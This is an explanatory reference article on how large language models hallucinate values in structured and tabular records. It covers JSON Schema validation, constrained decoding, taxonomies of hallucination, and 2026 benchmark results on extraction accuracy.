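# Hallucination in structured and tabular records generated by large language models

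## How a language model writes a record

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most people know these models as chatbots, but companies also use them to produce data, such as the fields of an invoice, a row in a customer database, or a table of imaginary patients for testing software. A *record* is a structured item made of named fields, and a *leaf value* is a single value inside it, such as the price of the second item on an invoice. A model hallucinates in a record when it fills a field with a value that is made up, taken from the wrong place, or inconsistent with the rest of the record. The software that receives the record may not detect the error.

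People commonly use language models to write records. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) drew on logs of about 9 million cases in which users of one open-source web-scraping library had a model turn a web page into a record. The logs all came from the second and third quarters of 2025.

### One token at a time

A language model writes a record as it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a few digits, a bracket or a quotation mark. At each step, the model processes the prompt and everything it has written so far, then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a special end marker or the output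 reaches a length limit.

If the record consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, and the software draws at random from the model's probabilities, the chance of getting exactly that record is

P(record | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The formula has no term for whether a value is true. A model copies a name from an email by giving high probability to that name's tokens, and it makes up a name the same way. Training makes models very good at copying, so most fields are correct. But the probabilities at each step add up to one, so the model always produces some token, even when nothing in the prompt determines which token is right.

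The order of the fields also matters, because the model does not go back and change a token, and each finished field becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. If the city comes before the postcode and the model writes the wrong city, it computes the postcode from text that includes the mistake. According to OpenAI's guide *Structured outputs*, the fields come out in the order in which the schema lists them. Anthropic's guide, also called *Structured outputs*, describes the same order except that required fields come before optional ones. Many current models write out some reasoning before they start on the record, which gives them a chance to work out values first, though they also write the reasoning token by token.

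### How the schema reaches the model

A developer who wants records of a fixed shape writes a *schema*, a formal description of the fields, their types, which are required and which values each may take. The simplest way to use a schema is to paste it into the prompt. The template Brach and colleagues used to compare several models has four lines: an instruction to extract data according to the schema, the schema, the content of the web page, and an instruction to return only valid JSON. JSON is a plain-text notation for records, with braces around an object and square brackets around a list. A model trained on a lot of JSON will usually comply, but the prompt can't guarantee that it will.

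The developer can also give the schema to the software that runs the model, which then blocks any token that would violate the schema. This is called constrained decoding. The two methods are often used together. Anthropic's service, for example, compiles the schema into a grammar that restricts the output and adds an instruction to the prompt explaining the expected format. According to Anthropic, the output may still not match the schema if the model refuses the request, the response reaches its length limit, or a value from a fixed list is capitalized differently.

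*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) separated the effects of putting a schema in the prompt from those of enforcing it through a software setting. It tested 22 open models, with GPT-4o for reference, on turning workplace emails into JSON under five set-ups. The set-ups differed in whether the prompt contained the schema and an example, and in whether the software setting was off, required JSON of any shape, or required JSON that matched the full schema. In one set-up, only the software setting contained the schema, and the prompt did not mention structure. The software could then restrict the model to the right field names, but the prompt lacked the schema's descriptions of what belonged in each field.

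Output that parses and meets the schema is *schema-valid*. The term covers form only, and a schema-valid record can be false in every field.

### A support ticket

The schemas in question are mostly written in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON. Here is a short one for an IT support ticket, loosely based on a task in LLMStructBench:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
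    "employee_name": {"type": "string"},
    "employee_id": {"type": "string"},
    "issue": {"type": "string"},
    "severity": {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high"]},
    "phone": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "affected_systems": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "minItems": 1
    }
  },
  "required": ["employee_name", "employee_id", "issue",
               "severity", "phone", "affected_systems"]
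}
```

Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2022), in *JSON Schema Validation*, define what a validator, the program that compares a record with its schema, has to check for each keyword:

- `type` sets the kind of value: string, number, integer, boolean (true or false), object, array (a list) or null. Where the schema gives several types, any of them will do, so `phone` accepts either a string or null.
- `null` is a value, not a keyword. It is JSON's explicit way of writing "nothing here", and it passes only where the schema allows it.
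- `required` lists the fields that must be present. It tests for the name of the field and nothing more, so a `phone` field that holds null counts as present.
- `enum` limits a field to a fixed list of values.
- `minItems` sets the smallest number of entries that a list may hold. Without it, an empty list passes.

A value has to satisfy every keyword that applies to it, and this is easy to get wrong. One example in OpenAI's guide lets a temperature unit be a string or null, but its `enum` contains only "F" and "C", so null would fail under the standard's definition.

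AI companies support different subsets of the schema language. OpenAI's service accepts a schema only if every field is marked as required, and its guide suggests allowing null for optional values. Anthropic's service accepts `minItems` only with the values 0 and 1. Both services also require the line `"additionalProperties": false`, which bars fields the schema does not list. The ticket schema omits this line for brevity, so a developer would have to add it before using either service.

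Now suppose the model receives this email along with the schema:

> Hello, this is Marta Oduya in accounts. I get a permission error whenever I open the shared drive. High severity please, we close the books tonight.

and returns this record:

```json
{
  "employee_name": "Marta Oduya",
  "employee_id": "KT418C",
  "issue": "Permission error when opening the shared drive",
  "severity": "high",
  "phone": null,
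  "affected_systems": ["shared drive"]
}
```

Five of the six fields are right, including `phone`, where null records that Marta gave no number. She gave no employee ID either, but the model made one up, "KT418C". The record is still schema-valid because the schema requires a string in that field. The string "unknown" would also have been valid, without giving a false ID. The emails in LLMStructBench contain all the information their schemas call for, so that benchmark measures how well models copy information and provides little evidence about what they do when information is missing.

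A stricter schema would not help much here. If the developer required two letters, three digits and a letter, "KT418C" would still match. JSON Schema also has a `format` keyword for values such as dates and email addresses, but it covers only how the value is written. Wright and colleagues note that nobody should expect a validator to send an email or otherwise check that the thing named exists. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a proposed starting point for a new version of the standard, allows a keyword to accept or reject a record only on the basis of the schema and the record itself, and leaves checks against outside data to separate tools. Someone would have to check Marta's email or the staff directory to find out that her ID is false.

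### What makes a value right

The email determines whether a value is right because the task was *extraction*, which means filling a record from a given source, such as a document or transcript. A value is right if the source supports it, even if the source is wrong. For example, if an invoice states the wrong total, the field should contain the total as stated.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extraction from text passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. In one example, a passage supported "country music artist" as someone's occupation, and a model returned "American country music artist". The musician may well be American, but the answer is an error because the added word did not come from the passage. The benchmark's main score is also strict about wording, so "United States" counts as wrong where the reference answer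 is "American".

In *recall from memory*, the model has no source and has to answer from what it retained in training. One example in OpenAI's guide is a prompt for the winner of the 2020 World Series, to be returned as a record with one field, `winner`. A value is right if it matches the world, so checking it requires a reference from outside the conversation. Giving the model a search tool brings the task much closer to extraction. Google's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, pairs a question about the latest European football championship with web search, so that the model can take the winner and the scorers from web pages.

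*Table synthesis* means generating new rows that resemble a real dataset without copying it. A hospital might want this in order to share realistic data without sharing its patients. Since the model handles text, software first writes each real row out as a line, for instance

`age is 41, postcode is 10115, city is Berlin`

or simply `41,10115,Berlin`. The developer puts a few such lines in the prompt, or trains the model further on thousands of them. The model then writes new lines in the same style, one token after another, and a parser cuts them back into columns.

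A generated row describes no real person, so there is no true age to compare with a value such as 41. The row's values can still be judged by two other standards. First, the generated table should have about the same mix of ages and cities as the real one, in about the same combinations. This standard applies to many rows together and cannot be used to judge a single row. Second, each row should follow the rules between columns. For example, a postcode determines the city, a relationship that database designers call a *functional dependency*. The row `41,10115,Munich` breaks this rule because 10115 is a Berlin postcode, even though 41, 10115 and Munich are each valid values.

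An ordinary schema tends to miss conflicts between fields, such as a postcode that doesn't belong to the city listed with it. Dusseault and colleagues point out that a validator can apply most JSON Schema keywords without looking at data elsewhere in the same record. This makes validation fast, but the validator will usually approve the postcode and the city separately without checking that they match.

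### Why a false value is hard to notice

A model summarising Marta's email in prose could write that she gave no employee ID, or that someone should look it up. In a record, the `employee_id` field takes one string, and the schema has no place to note doubt about it. The record also leaves out the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, so "KT418C" looks the same whether the model gave those tokens a probability of 98 percent or 5 percent.

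Singh and colleagues argue that errors in JSON fields are harder to catch than errors in free text because the format and type are correct and the value is plausible. In one of their meeting transcripts, a product's target market is people aged 15 to 35, but a model filled the field with "25 to 35". Only someone who compares the field with the transcript would see the error. The argument is sensible, but it rests on examples like this. They did not test whether people catch fewer such errors in JSON fields than in free text.

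Often no person reads the record. A ticketing program checks that the fields are present and of the right type, then looks up KT418C. Ideally the ID matches nobody, because if it belongs to a colleague, the ticket goes into that colleague's file. A missing field would have caused less trouble, since the program could have stopped with an error. Tenckhoff and colleagues similarly write that a wrong value "can silently corrupt downstream logic", and they give values three times the weight of field names in their accuracy score.

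Many programs ask the model to try again when its output fails to parse, but a false employee ID can parse correctly and so does not trigger a retry. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, puts wrong answers that satisfy the schema in a separate error class and notes that such retries repair broken JSON but leave these answers unchanged. Companies that sell schema enforcement promise only that the output will have the right form. OpenAI warns that the output can still contain mistakes, and Google advises developers to validate the values in their own code.

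Brach and colleagues took 100 records that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, had extracted from web pages. All were schema-valid because the team had already discarded any that were not. Three of the researchers compared every leaf value with its source page by hand. They changed 272 of the 858 values, almost a third, and edited 77 of the 100 records.

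## How hallucinated values are classified

The 272 values that Brach and colleagues corrected by hand may contain different kinds of errors. A wrong price, for example, may be an invented number, the real price of another product, or the right number without its currency, and each needs a different repair. Researchers built the best-known classifications of such errors for prose, such as summaries and chat answers. Several studies from 2026 add distinctions for records and other structured output.

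### Three ways to divide hallucinations

The oldest common division is between *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, which Ji and colleagues took up in a 2023 survey. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives Ji and colleagues' definitions, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic hallucination can't be verified against it.

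*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" is intrinsic because it contradicts the reference. An answer that names Jane Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797 is extrinsic if the reference doesn't give that date. The date may well be correct, so an extrinsic hallucination can be true.

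According to Alansari and Luqman, Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types. A *factuality* hallucination departs from the real world, either by contradicting a known fact, as when a model names Dammam as the capital of Saudi Arabia, or by fabricating something, such as a woman who travelled to Mars. A *faithfulness* hallucination departs from what the user supplied or from the output's own logic. It has three subtypes, in which the model ignores the instruction, changes or ignores facts in the text it received, or contradicts itself.

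Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with:

- *Input-conflicting*: the output deviates from the user's instruction or source material. In their example, a summary renames a friend called Hill as Lucas.
- *Context-conflicting*: the output contradicts what the model wrote earlier. A model introduces the basketball commissioner as Silver and later calls him Stern, the name of a former commissioner.
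- *Fact-conflicting*: the output contradicts world knowledge, or world knowledge cannot confirm it. A model names the wrong woman as the mother of a Portuguese king.

Classification schemes differ in what they mean by "context." In Huang and colleagues' scheme, a context inconsistency is a conflict with the source passage, while Zhang and colleagues use "context" to mean the model's own earlier output. Zhang and colleagues also treat incomplete answers as a separate problem from hallucination, which matters for records because fields are often missing.

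### What later work added

Li and colleagues offer a formal definition. If F(q) is the set of acceptable responses to a query q, then a response LLM(q) is a hallucination whenever

LLM(q) ∉ F(q)

Under Li and colleagues' definition, one wrong digit makes a whole record a hallucination. The definition also rejects a correct value in different words unless the set of accepted outputs includes that wording, a weakness they acknowledge. Their category of *procedural hallucination* is more useful for records. It covers output that is entirely true but that the model had no sound basis for, such as a correctly guessed employee ID.

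*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) adds categories for confusion about time, ethical violations and errors specific to tasks such as writing code. But Cossio defines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data or with reality, so a true detail missing from the source is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition but not under his. Researchers who report a rate of extrinsic hallucinations need to state which definition they use.

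*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed of the 2025 schemes, with 11 categories in five groups. The first three groups below concern faithfulness, and the other two concern factuality.

- **Instruction.** *Task type inconsistency* means doing a different task from the one requested. *Task requirement inconsistency* means getting the format, length, subject or tone wrong.
- **Input.** *Contradiction with input content* is a conflict with the source. *Baseless information* is an unsupported addition in a task that calls for strict adherence to the source. *Information omission* leaves out details in a task that calls for all of them.
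- **Output.** *Contradiction within output content* covers conflicting statements and flawed reasoning. *Structural incoherence* covers repetition and disjointed statements.
- **Known facts.** A *factual recall error* gets a single fact wrong. A *factual inference error* muddles people, periods, or causes and effects.
- **Fabrication.** A *fabricated entity* has no basis in the real world. A *fictional attribution* attaches an unverifiable claim or quotation to a real entity.

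For Xu and colleagues, then, an omission can be a hallucination.

The scheme is still designed for prose. To make training examples, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, insert errors into correct stories, summaries, paraphrases, dialogues and answers. One of their tasks, data-to-text, uses structured data, but only as input for the model to write about. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) sorts errors in Arabic answers from one 9-billion-parameter model into five broad types and 22 narrow ones. It attaches each label to a span, or stretch of text, in the answer.

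Labelling spans works less well for records than for prose because a value can be acceptable on its own but wrong for its field. Annotators therefore have to judge the field and the value together.

Alansari and Luqman write that hallucination appears mainly in open-ended text and less often where a model chooses from predefined options. An enum is safer than a free-text field against invented labels, but it doesn't stop a model from choosing a value without evidence. If an email gives no hint of how serious a problem is, picking "high" from the list is as unsupported as making up a phone number.

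### Five errors in one ticket

The support ticket from Marta Oduya in accounts shows where these schemes fit. She had asked for high severity because her team was closing the books that night. Suppose a model turns her email into this record:

```json
{
  "employee_name": "Marta Oduya",
  "employee_id": "accounts",
  "issue": "Permission error on the shared drive, low priority",
  "severity": "high",
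  "phone": "555-0142",
  "affected_systems": ["shared drive", "payroll"],
  "deadline": "tonight"
}
```

The record is schema-valid, because the ticket schema as written does not bar extra fields.

Marta gave no phone number, so `phone` should be null, but the model filled in 555-0142. This error fits well in all the schemes, as an extrinsic hallucination, a faithfulness error, a conflict with the input, or baseless information. Zhang and colleagues classify a similar error as input-conflicting, in which LLaMA 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, named a Japanese temple that the source paragraphs never mentioned. If 555-0142 is Marta's real number, the value is factually correct but still an extraction error.

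A model can copy a value correctly from the source but put it in the wrong field. For example, a record generated from an email lists Marta's employee ID as "accounts", which is the email's word for her department. An annotator looking for invented text would find nothing, because the word is in the email. Annotators could also disagree about whether the error is extrinsic, since the email contains no ID, or intrinsic, since the email uses the word for her department. None of Xu and colleagues' 11 categories is specifically for misplaced text. The nearest is contradiction with input content, which they say often comes from misunderstanding the input.

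The extra "payroll" entry in the list is baseless information because Marta never mentioned payroll. This classification depends on the rest of her email. If she had written that payroll was working normally, the same entry would contradict her and be intrinsic. A second "shared drive" entry would be neither baseless nor intrinsic, and Xu and colleagues would probably classify it as structural incoherence.

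A model may invent a field name, for example by adding a `deadline` field that isn't in the schema but filling it with a true value from the email. Neither the intrinsic nor the extrinsic label covers this error. The other schemes can count it as a failure to follow the instruction, and therefore as a hallucination, even though the value is true.

Two fields can contradict each other, as when `issue` contains "low priority" and `severity` is "high". This error is context-conflicting in Zhang and colleagues' sense. It also conflicts with the input, because Marta asked for high severity. When two extracted fields disagree, at least one usually disagrees with the source too, so the same mistake belongs in two categories. These categories are hard to separate even in prose. A detection model that Xu and colleagues trained on their examples noticeably confused contradictions with the input and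 contradictions within the output. Table synthesis has no source to check against, so a conflict between fields may be the only sign that a row is wrong.

### Distinctions for records

Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, compare records that models extract from PDF documents with reference records that people filled in. They give every field one of three states. A field is *present* if it holds a value, *null* if it is explicitly empty, and *missing* if the output does not contain it at all. Comparing the states separates errors that a simple right-or-wrong score lumps together:

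- If the reference has a value and the field is missing from the output, the error is an *omission*.
- If the reference is null and the output has a value, the error is a *hallucination*.
- If both have values and the model extracted its value incorrectly, the error is one of *accuracy*.

Invalid JSON and wrong nesting are *structural* errors. Ferguson and colleagues separate omission from hallucination because omission loses true information, whereas hallucination can put false information into the systems that use the record.

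A model can also write null where the reference has a value, which loses information just as a missing field does. Ferguson and colleagues' software applies a policy to each combination of states before it compares values. With OpenAI's service, a null in place of a value matters more than a missing field, because the output must include every field. A model that overlooks a value can only write null or something else in its place.

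Under this scheme, the value in Marta's `phone` field is a hallucination. Her `employee_id` is harder to classify because the ticket schema accepts only a string there, so no valid reference record could contain null. A benchmark can count a value as a hallucination for filling an empty field only if its schema allows that field to be empty. Even with a null reference, the scheme would put "accounts" in the same class as a made-up ID, because the states show that the field should be empty but not where the value came from. If the schema also had a `department` field and the model left it out, putting "accounts" in the wrong field would count as two errors, an omission and a hallucination.

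Lists need another step, because a program has to decide which entries to compare. For lists of objects, Ferguson and colleagues have a language model pair each item in the output with an item in the reference. Unpaired reference items are misses, and unpaired output items are *spurious*. They call spurious items potential hallucinations. The word "potential" is appropriate because a spurious item may be invented, duplicated, or a real item from another part of the document.

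Singh and colleagues list five types of failure in the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB), in order of how serious they consider them in production:

1. Parse failures: the output is not valid JSON.
2. Schema violations: the JSON is valid but lacks a required field or has the wrong nesting.
3. Value errors: the structure is right and the content is wrong.
4. Missing paths: the model leaves out fields.
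5. Type mismatches: the value is right but has the wrong type, such as the string "42" instead of the number 42.

The error types overlap, since leaving out a required field is both a schema violation and a missing path. Most of them concern the form of the record, so an invented phone number, a department in the ID field and a misread date all count as value errors.

Singh and colleagues separate value errors from differences in format, which also lower their exact-match score. They treat "First of December" for "December 1st" as a harmless difference, along with an ISBN that lacks the prefix "ISBN:". But they count "ISITEK" for "ISITEK Project" as a value error because the model dropped a word from the source. This classification depends on a judgment about which words matter, and another team could reasonably judge differently.

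Surplus entries have no type of their own in SOB. The score for values runs only over the paths in the reference, so by itself it ignores anything extra. To compensate, Singh and colleagues compare the two sets of paths using F1, a combination of precision (the share of the output's paths that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's paths that are in the output). Marta's record has eight leaf paths. A reference record would have six, all of them among the eight, so

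F1 = 2 × (6/8) × (6/6) ÷ (6/8 + 6/6) ≈ 0.86

On text passages, SOB sets a record's value score to zero if F1 is below 0.95. The ticket would score zero, and the invented "payroll" and the true but unwanted deadline would count equally against it.

*RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests models that read Indian outpatient prescriptions, grades invented values by the harm they could do. It classifies a value in a blank clinical field, or an invented lab test, as clinically misleading, and invented administrative details as wrong but not dangerous. Correct content in the wrong data type, such as a string in place of a list, is a structural error and not a hallucination. The benchmark also exempts the active ingredient of a medicine, which the model has to infer from pharmacology instead of reading it off the page. Checking for support in the source is a fair test only of fields that the model should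 copy, and a schema can also include fields that it should infer.

All these schemes look at the finished record. Rahmanian and colleagues instead asked at which step an error entered. They studied class diagrams in UML, a notation for software design, which a model writes as code after reasoning about a description. Their taxonomy has 11 subtypes in three dimensions:

- *Prompt faithfulness* concerns the step from the description to the reasoning. For a movie shop, a model added a class for suppliers that the description never mentioned.
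- *Code faithfulness* concerns the step from the reasoning to the code. A model planned an account with a number and a balance, then wrote code with only the balance.
- *Reasoning quality* concerns the reasoning itself. A model changed its mind several times about whether to include a factory, without settling the question from the text.

In 60 hand-labelled runs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, 48.2 percent of the hallucinations were code faithfulness errors, 30.9 percent were prompt faithfulness errors and 20.9 percent were reasoning quality errors. In 20 runs of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompt faithfulness errors were the most common, so the proportions depend on the model. Annotators agreed much less about reasoning quality than about code faithfulness.

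The approach would also work for JSON records from models that reason before answering. A model might correctly note that Marta gave no ID and then write one anyway, or it might misread her department as an ID from the start. The final record would look the same in both cases, but comparing it with the model's reasoning could reveal only the first error.

### Invented text and misplaced text

Two audits of extraction found that most false entries were real text from the source. The earlier one is now history. Han, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, started with ChatGPT and later extended the work to a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. They had the model pick out items such as names, relations, events and opinions and label each with a type. They then sorted its errors on four tasks into seven kinds, of which four matter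 most here:

- An *unmentioned span* is text that the input does not contain.
- An *unannotated span* is an answer that the human annotators had not marked.
- An *incorrect type* is the right text with the wrong label from the permitted list.
- An *undefined type* is the right text with a label that is not on the list.

An incorrect type is like a value in the wrong field, and an undefined type is like an invented field name. Across the four tasks, GPT-4 produced 1,880 false positives, of which 38 (2 percent) were unmentioned spans. Unannotated spans made up 71 to 81 percent of the false positives in three tasks. In the fourth, which involved names of people, places and organizations, incorrect types were the largest category, at half of the false positives.

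This is strong evidence that GPT-4 rarely invented text on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about misplacement, because an unannotated span may be a correct answer that the annotators missed. Han and colleagues took the large number of unannotated spans as a reason to doubt the annotations.

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, dealt with this ambiguity by also checking whether each extracted item belonged to the event in question. The task was to extract attacker groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from long reports on cyberattacks. Qian sampled 360 items from the output of two low-cost 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Two other language models labelled the items, and a third settled disagreements. Qian weighted the results to represent the full output.

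Background mentions made up 65.6 percent. These items, such as a vulnerability from an earlier incident, appear in the report but are not part of the attack it describes. Another 19.9 percent were relevant to the attack but missing from the reference, which lists only the main items. Just 1.2 percent had no support in the text.

Qian presents these as shares of the false positives, but they add up to 100 percent only if the 10.0 percent of items that were correct are included. Excluding those raises background mentions to about 73 percent and unsupported items to 1.3 percent, which does not change the conclusion. The check for support was deliberately lenient, so the unsupported share is a lower bound. A stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, showed a similar pattern for vulnerabilities, the only type for which Qian reports that model's figure. In that case, 99.7 percent of its false positives appeared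 somewhere in the report.

Qian also planted text to see whether models would misplace it. In one test, Qian added a sentence about a fake vulnerability, explicitly marked as unrelated to the case, to each of 45 reports. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still attached the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7 percent of cases, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 4.5 percent.

The two audits do not show that models rarely fabricate values in records, because neither tested a required field whose answer was missing from the source. In one prompt, Han and colleagues also told the model to return an empty list if it found nothing. Cyberattack reports contain many names that a model can put in the wrong field, and GLM-5.3-Flash returned about 15 vulnerabilities per report where the reference had at most two. Marta's ticket is nearly the opposite case, because it required an ID and her short email did not contain one.

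The audits show the limits of simply checking that each value occurs somewhere in the source. This check would catch "555-0142" but accept "accounts".

### How the terms fit together

Xu and colleagues match their categories to those of earlier surveys, but none of the works above matches the survey terms one by one to errors in records. The matching in this table is original to this reference and assumes extraction from a source. The "conflicts with" column uses Zhang and colleagues' terms.

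| Error in the record | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Factuality or faithfulness | Conflicts with | Closest of the 11 categories | Terms from record and extraction studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value where null is right | Extrinsic | Faithfulness; also factuality if false in the world | Input | Baseless information | Hallucination, value error |
| Source text in the wrong field | Either, depending on the reading | Faithfulness | Input | Contradiction with input content | Value error, incorrect type |
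| Surplus list entry, invented | Extrinsic, or intrinsic if the source rules it out | Faithfulness | Input | Baseless information | Spurious item |
| Surplus list entry, real text from another context | Either, depending on the source | Faithfulness | Input | Contradiction with input content | Spurious item, background mention |
| Invented field name with a true value | No place | Faithfulness (instruction) | Input (instruction) | Task requirement inconsistency | Undefined type; schema violation if the schema bars extra fields |
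| Two fields that contradict each other | Intrinsic if the source settles the matter | Faithfulness (logic) | Context, usually input too | Contradiction within output content | Value error in at least one field |
| True value left out | No place | Faithfulness | None; counts as incompleteness | Information omission | Omission, missing path |
| Right value in different words | Not a hallucination | Neither | None | None | Format mismatch |

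## How often valid records hold wrong values

Researchers count wrong values by comparing each record with a *gold record*, a version they take to be correct. In tests published during 2026, the best models got from 24 to 96 percent of the values right. The range is wide partly because some sources are much harder than others, and partly because the tests score records differently.

### Scoring a record

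A scoring program first flattens both records, which means that it lists every leaf value next to its path. An invoice with two items might flatten to this:

```
supplier          "Halden Tools"
due_date          "2026-03-01"
items[0].name     "drill"
items[0].price    80
items[1].name     "saw"
items[1].price    25
```

The number in square brackets is the item's position in the list, counting from zero. The program then checks whether the model's record has the same value at each path of the gold record. The share that match is the *value accuracy*, which Singh and colleagues use as the main score in the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB). If G is the set of gold paths, g(p) is the gold value at path p and m(p) is the model's value there,

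value accuracy = |{p ∈ G : m(p) = g(p)}| ÷ |G|

A model that gets one price wrong scores 5/6, or 83 percent, while one that extracts every value correctly but lists the saw before the drill scores only 2/6, because all four item paths hold different values. Singh and colleagues accept this penalty because they consider order part of the task for receipt lines or speaker turns.

*Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), a study of JSON output, uses two scores to distinguish misplaced values from lost ones. *Value preservation* is the share of gold values that appear anywhere in the output, and *value–path binding accuracy* is the share that appear at the right path. The invoice with the swapped items scores 100 percent on value preservation and 33 percent on binding accuracy.

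Other scorers match up the list items before comparing them. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a benchmark from the company LlamaIndex that shares its name with the one by Ferguson and colleagues, pair the items in whichever way leaves the fewest mismatches. Their score is an F1 over values. With C correct values, M values in the model's record and G in the gold record,

value F1 = 2C ÷ (M + G)

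Extra list entries raise M and so lower the score.

Tests also differ in how they score broken output. In SOB, a record that does not parse or does not meet the schema gets zero for its values, even if most of them are right. For scanned documents and meetings, SOB also reduces the value score gradually when paths are missing or extra. If the path F1 is 0.72, for example, the record keeps (0.72 ÷ 0.90)² = 64 percent of its value score.

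### Two models with the same score

Suppose a gold record has 10 leaf values, and 2 of them are null because the source does not give the information. Model A gets 7 of the 8 non-null values right, correctly returns null for one of the other two, and makes up a value for the last. Model B gets 6 of the 8 non-null values right and correctly returns null for the other two.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
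| Real values right | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Nulls left alone | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Value accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Nulls filled with a made-up value | 50% | 0% |

Value F1 does not separate the models either, since 2 × 8 ÷ (10 + 10) is also 0.8 for both. A second figure would:

fabrication rate = gold nulls that the model filled with made-up values ÷ all gold nulls

LLMStructBench has no null fields. On a test like this, A would score 87.5 percent and B 75 percent, so a company choosing by that test would pick A, the model that makes up values.

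Counting nulls does not necessarily solve the problem. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues give a correct null the same credit as a correct value, so a program that always returned null would score 70 percent on a form with 70 of its 100 boxes blank.

### Text passages, scanned documents and meetings

SOB, from April 2026, has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 from scanned or otherwise difficult PDFs, and 115 from meetings. The Wikipedia questions usually require combining two passages. All 21 models received the sources as text, including clean transcripts of the scans and meetings, so the results do not depend on how well a model processes images or audio. The meetings did not fit into one model's context. People wrote the schemas and gold records with help from a Gemini model, and spot checks suggested that about 3 percent of the gold records for text still contained errors.

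The best model was a different one for each source:

| Source | Best model | Value accuracy | Schema-valid records | Value accuracy in valid records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% | 85.4% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 99.5% | 67.5% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% | 27.6% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Invalid records score zero, so dividing value accuracy by the share of valid records gives the average value accuracy among the valid ones.

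Singh and colleagues write that 17 to 31 percent of the leaf values from text passages are wrong despite valid structure, but that range includes the zeros given to invalid records. Excluding them lowers the range to about 15 to 24 percent, which is still a little high because a valid record with a missing or extra list entry can also score zero. On scanned documents, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.9 percent overall but 71.1 percent on its valid records, where it did better than Gemma. Gemma scored higher overall because it almost always produced valid JSON.

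GPT-5.4 met the schema on 99.9 percent of the text records, but it got only 82.5 percent of the values right and produced an entirely correct record only 48.6 percent of the time. Having the provider enforce the schema made little difference to value accuracy in a small test on three models.

The main score requires an exact match, so some of the remaining errors are only differences in wording. Singh and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit for shared words. On text, GLM-4.7 rises from 83.0 percent by exact match to 88.4 percent by this second measure, so wording probably doesn't explain most of its errors. The second measure still gives no credit for equivalent answers that share no words, such as "USA" and "United States".

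The meeting result is much more sensitive to wording. Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 23.7 percent without partial credit and 46.4 percent with it. The questions ask for details such as the key technical decisions in a long discussion, and one gold entry reads "Write baseline for prototype". That is one person's summary of an agreed task, and a model could describe the same task correctly in other words. It could also list the tasks in a different order and get no credit for any of them. The 23.7 percent therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the values were false.

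SOB also turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, and ran GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini and one DeepSeek model at their lowest setting. Singh and colleagues argue that extraction needs little reasoning because the answer is already in the source. That is plausible for copying an invoice number, but less so for comparing facts from two passages or working out what a meeting decided. They give no comparison with reasoning on, so the scores may understate what the models can do. Their company, JigsawStack, also had its own extraction model in the test, and it came fifth on text.

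### Large schemas

The schemas in SOB are small, with a median of four or five fields. Ferguson and colleagues tested much larger ones in February 2026. Their benchmark has 35 PDFs and 12,867 gold values under five schemas, which range from 12 fields for sports results to 369 for company financial reports. They gave the PDFs to six models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

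None of the 42 attempts at the financial reports produced a valid record. Across all 210 attempts, 107 records were valid and 4.6 percent of the fields passed. That percentage is a poor measure of how often values were wrong, because an invalid record fails on every field and the financial reports supply 84 percent of all the fields. Of the 103 failures, 41 were empty replies, 31 had a stray comma before a closing bracket, and 20 came from Anthropic's limit of 100 pages per PDF. In the other 11, the document or the answer was too long.

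Ferguson and colleagues report 72.9 percent accuracy within the valid records, but their counts suggest a lower figure. The 107 valid records had 1,874 schema fields, of which 844, or 45 percent, passed. The higher figure may leave out some fields, such as lists, which can fail as a whole over one structural difference. The valid records were mostly the easier ones, so the models might have been less accurate on the financial reports even if the JSON had been valid.

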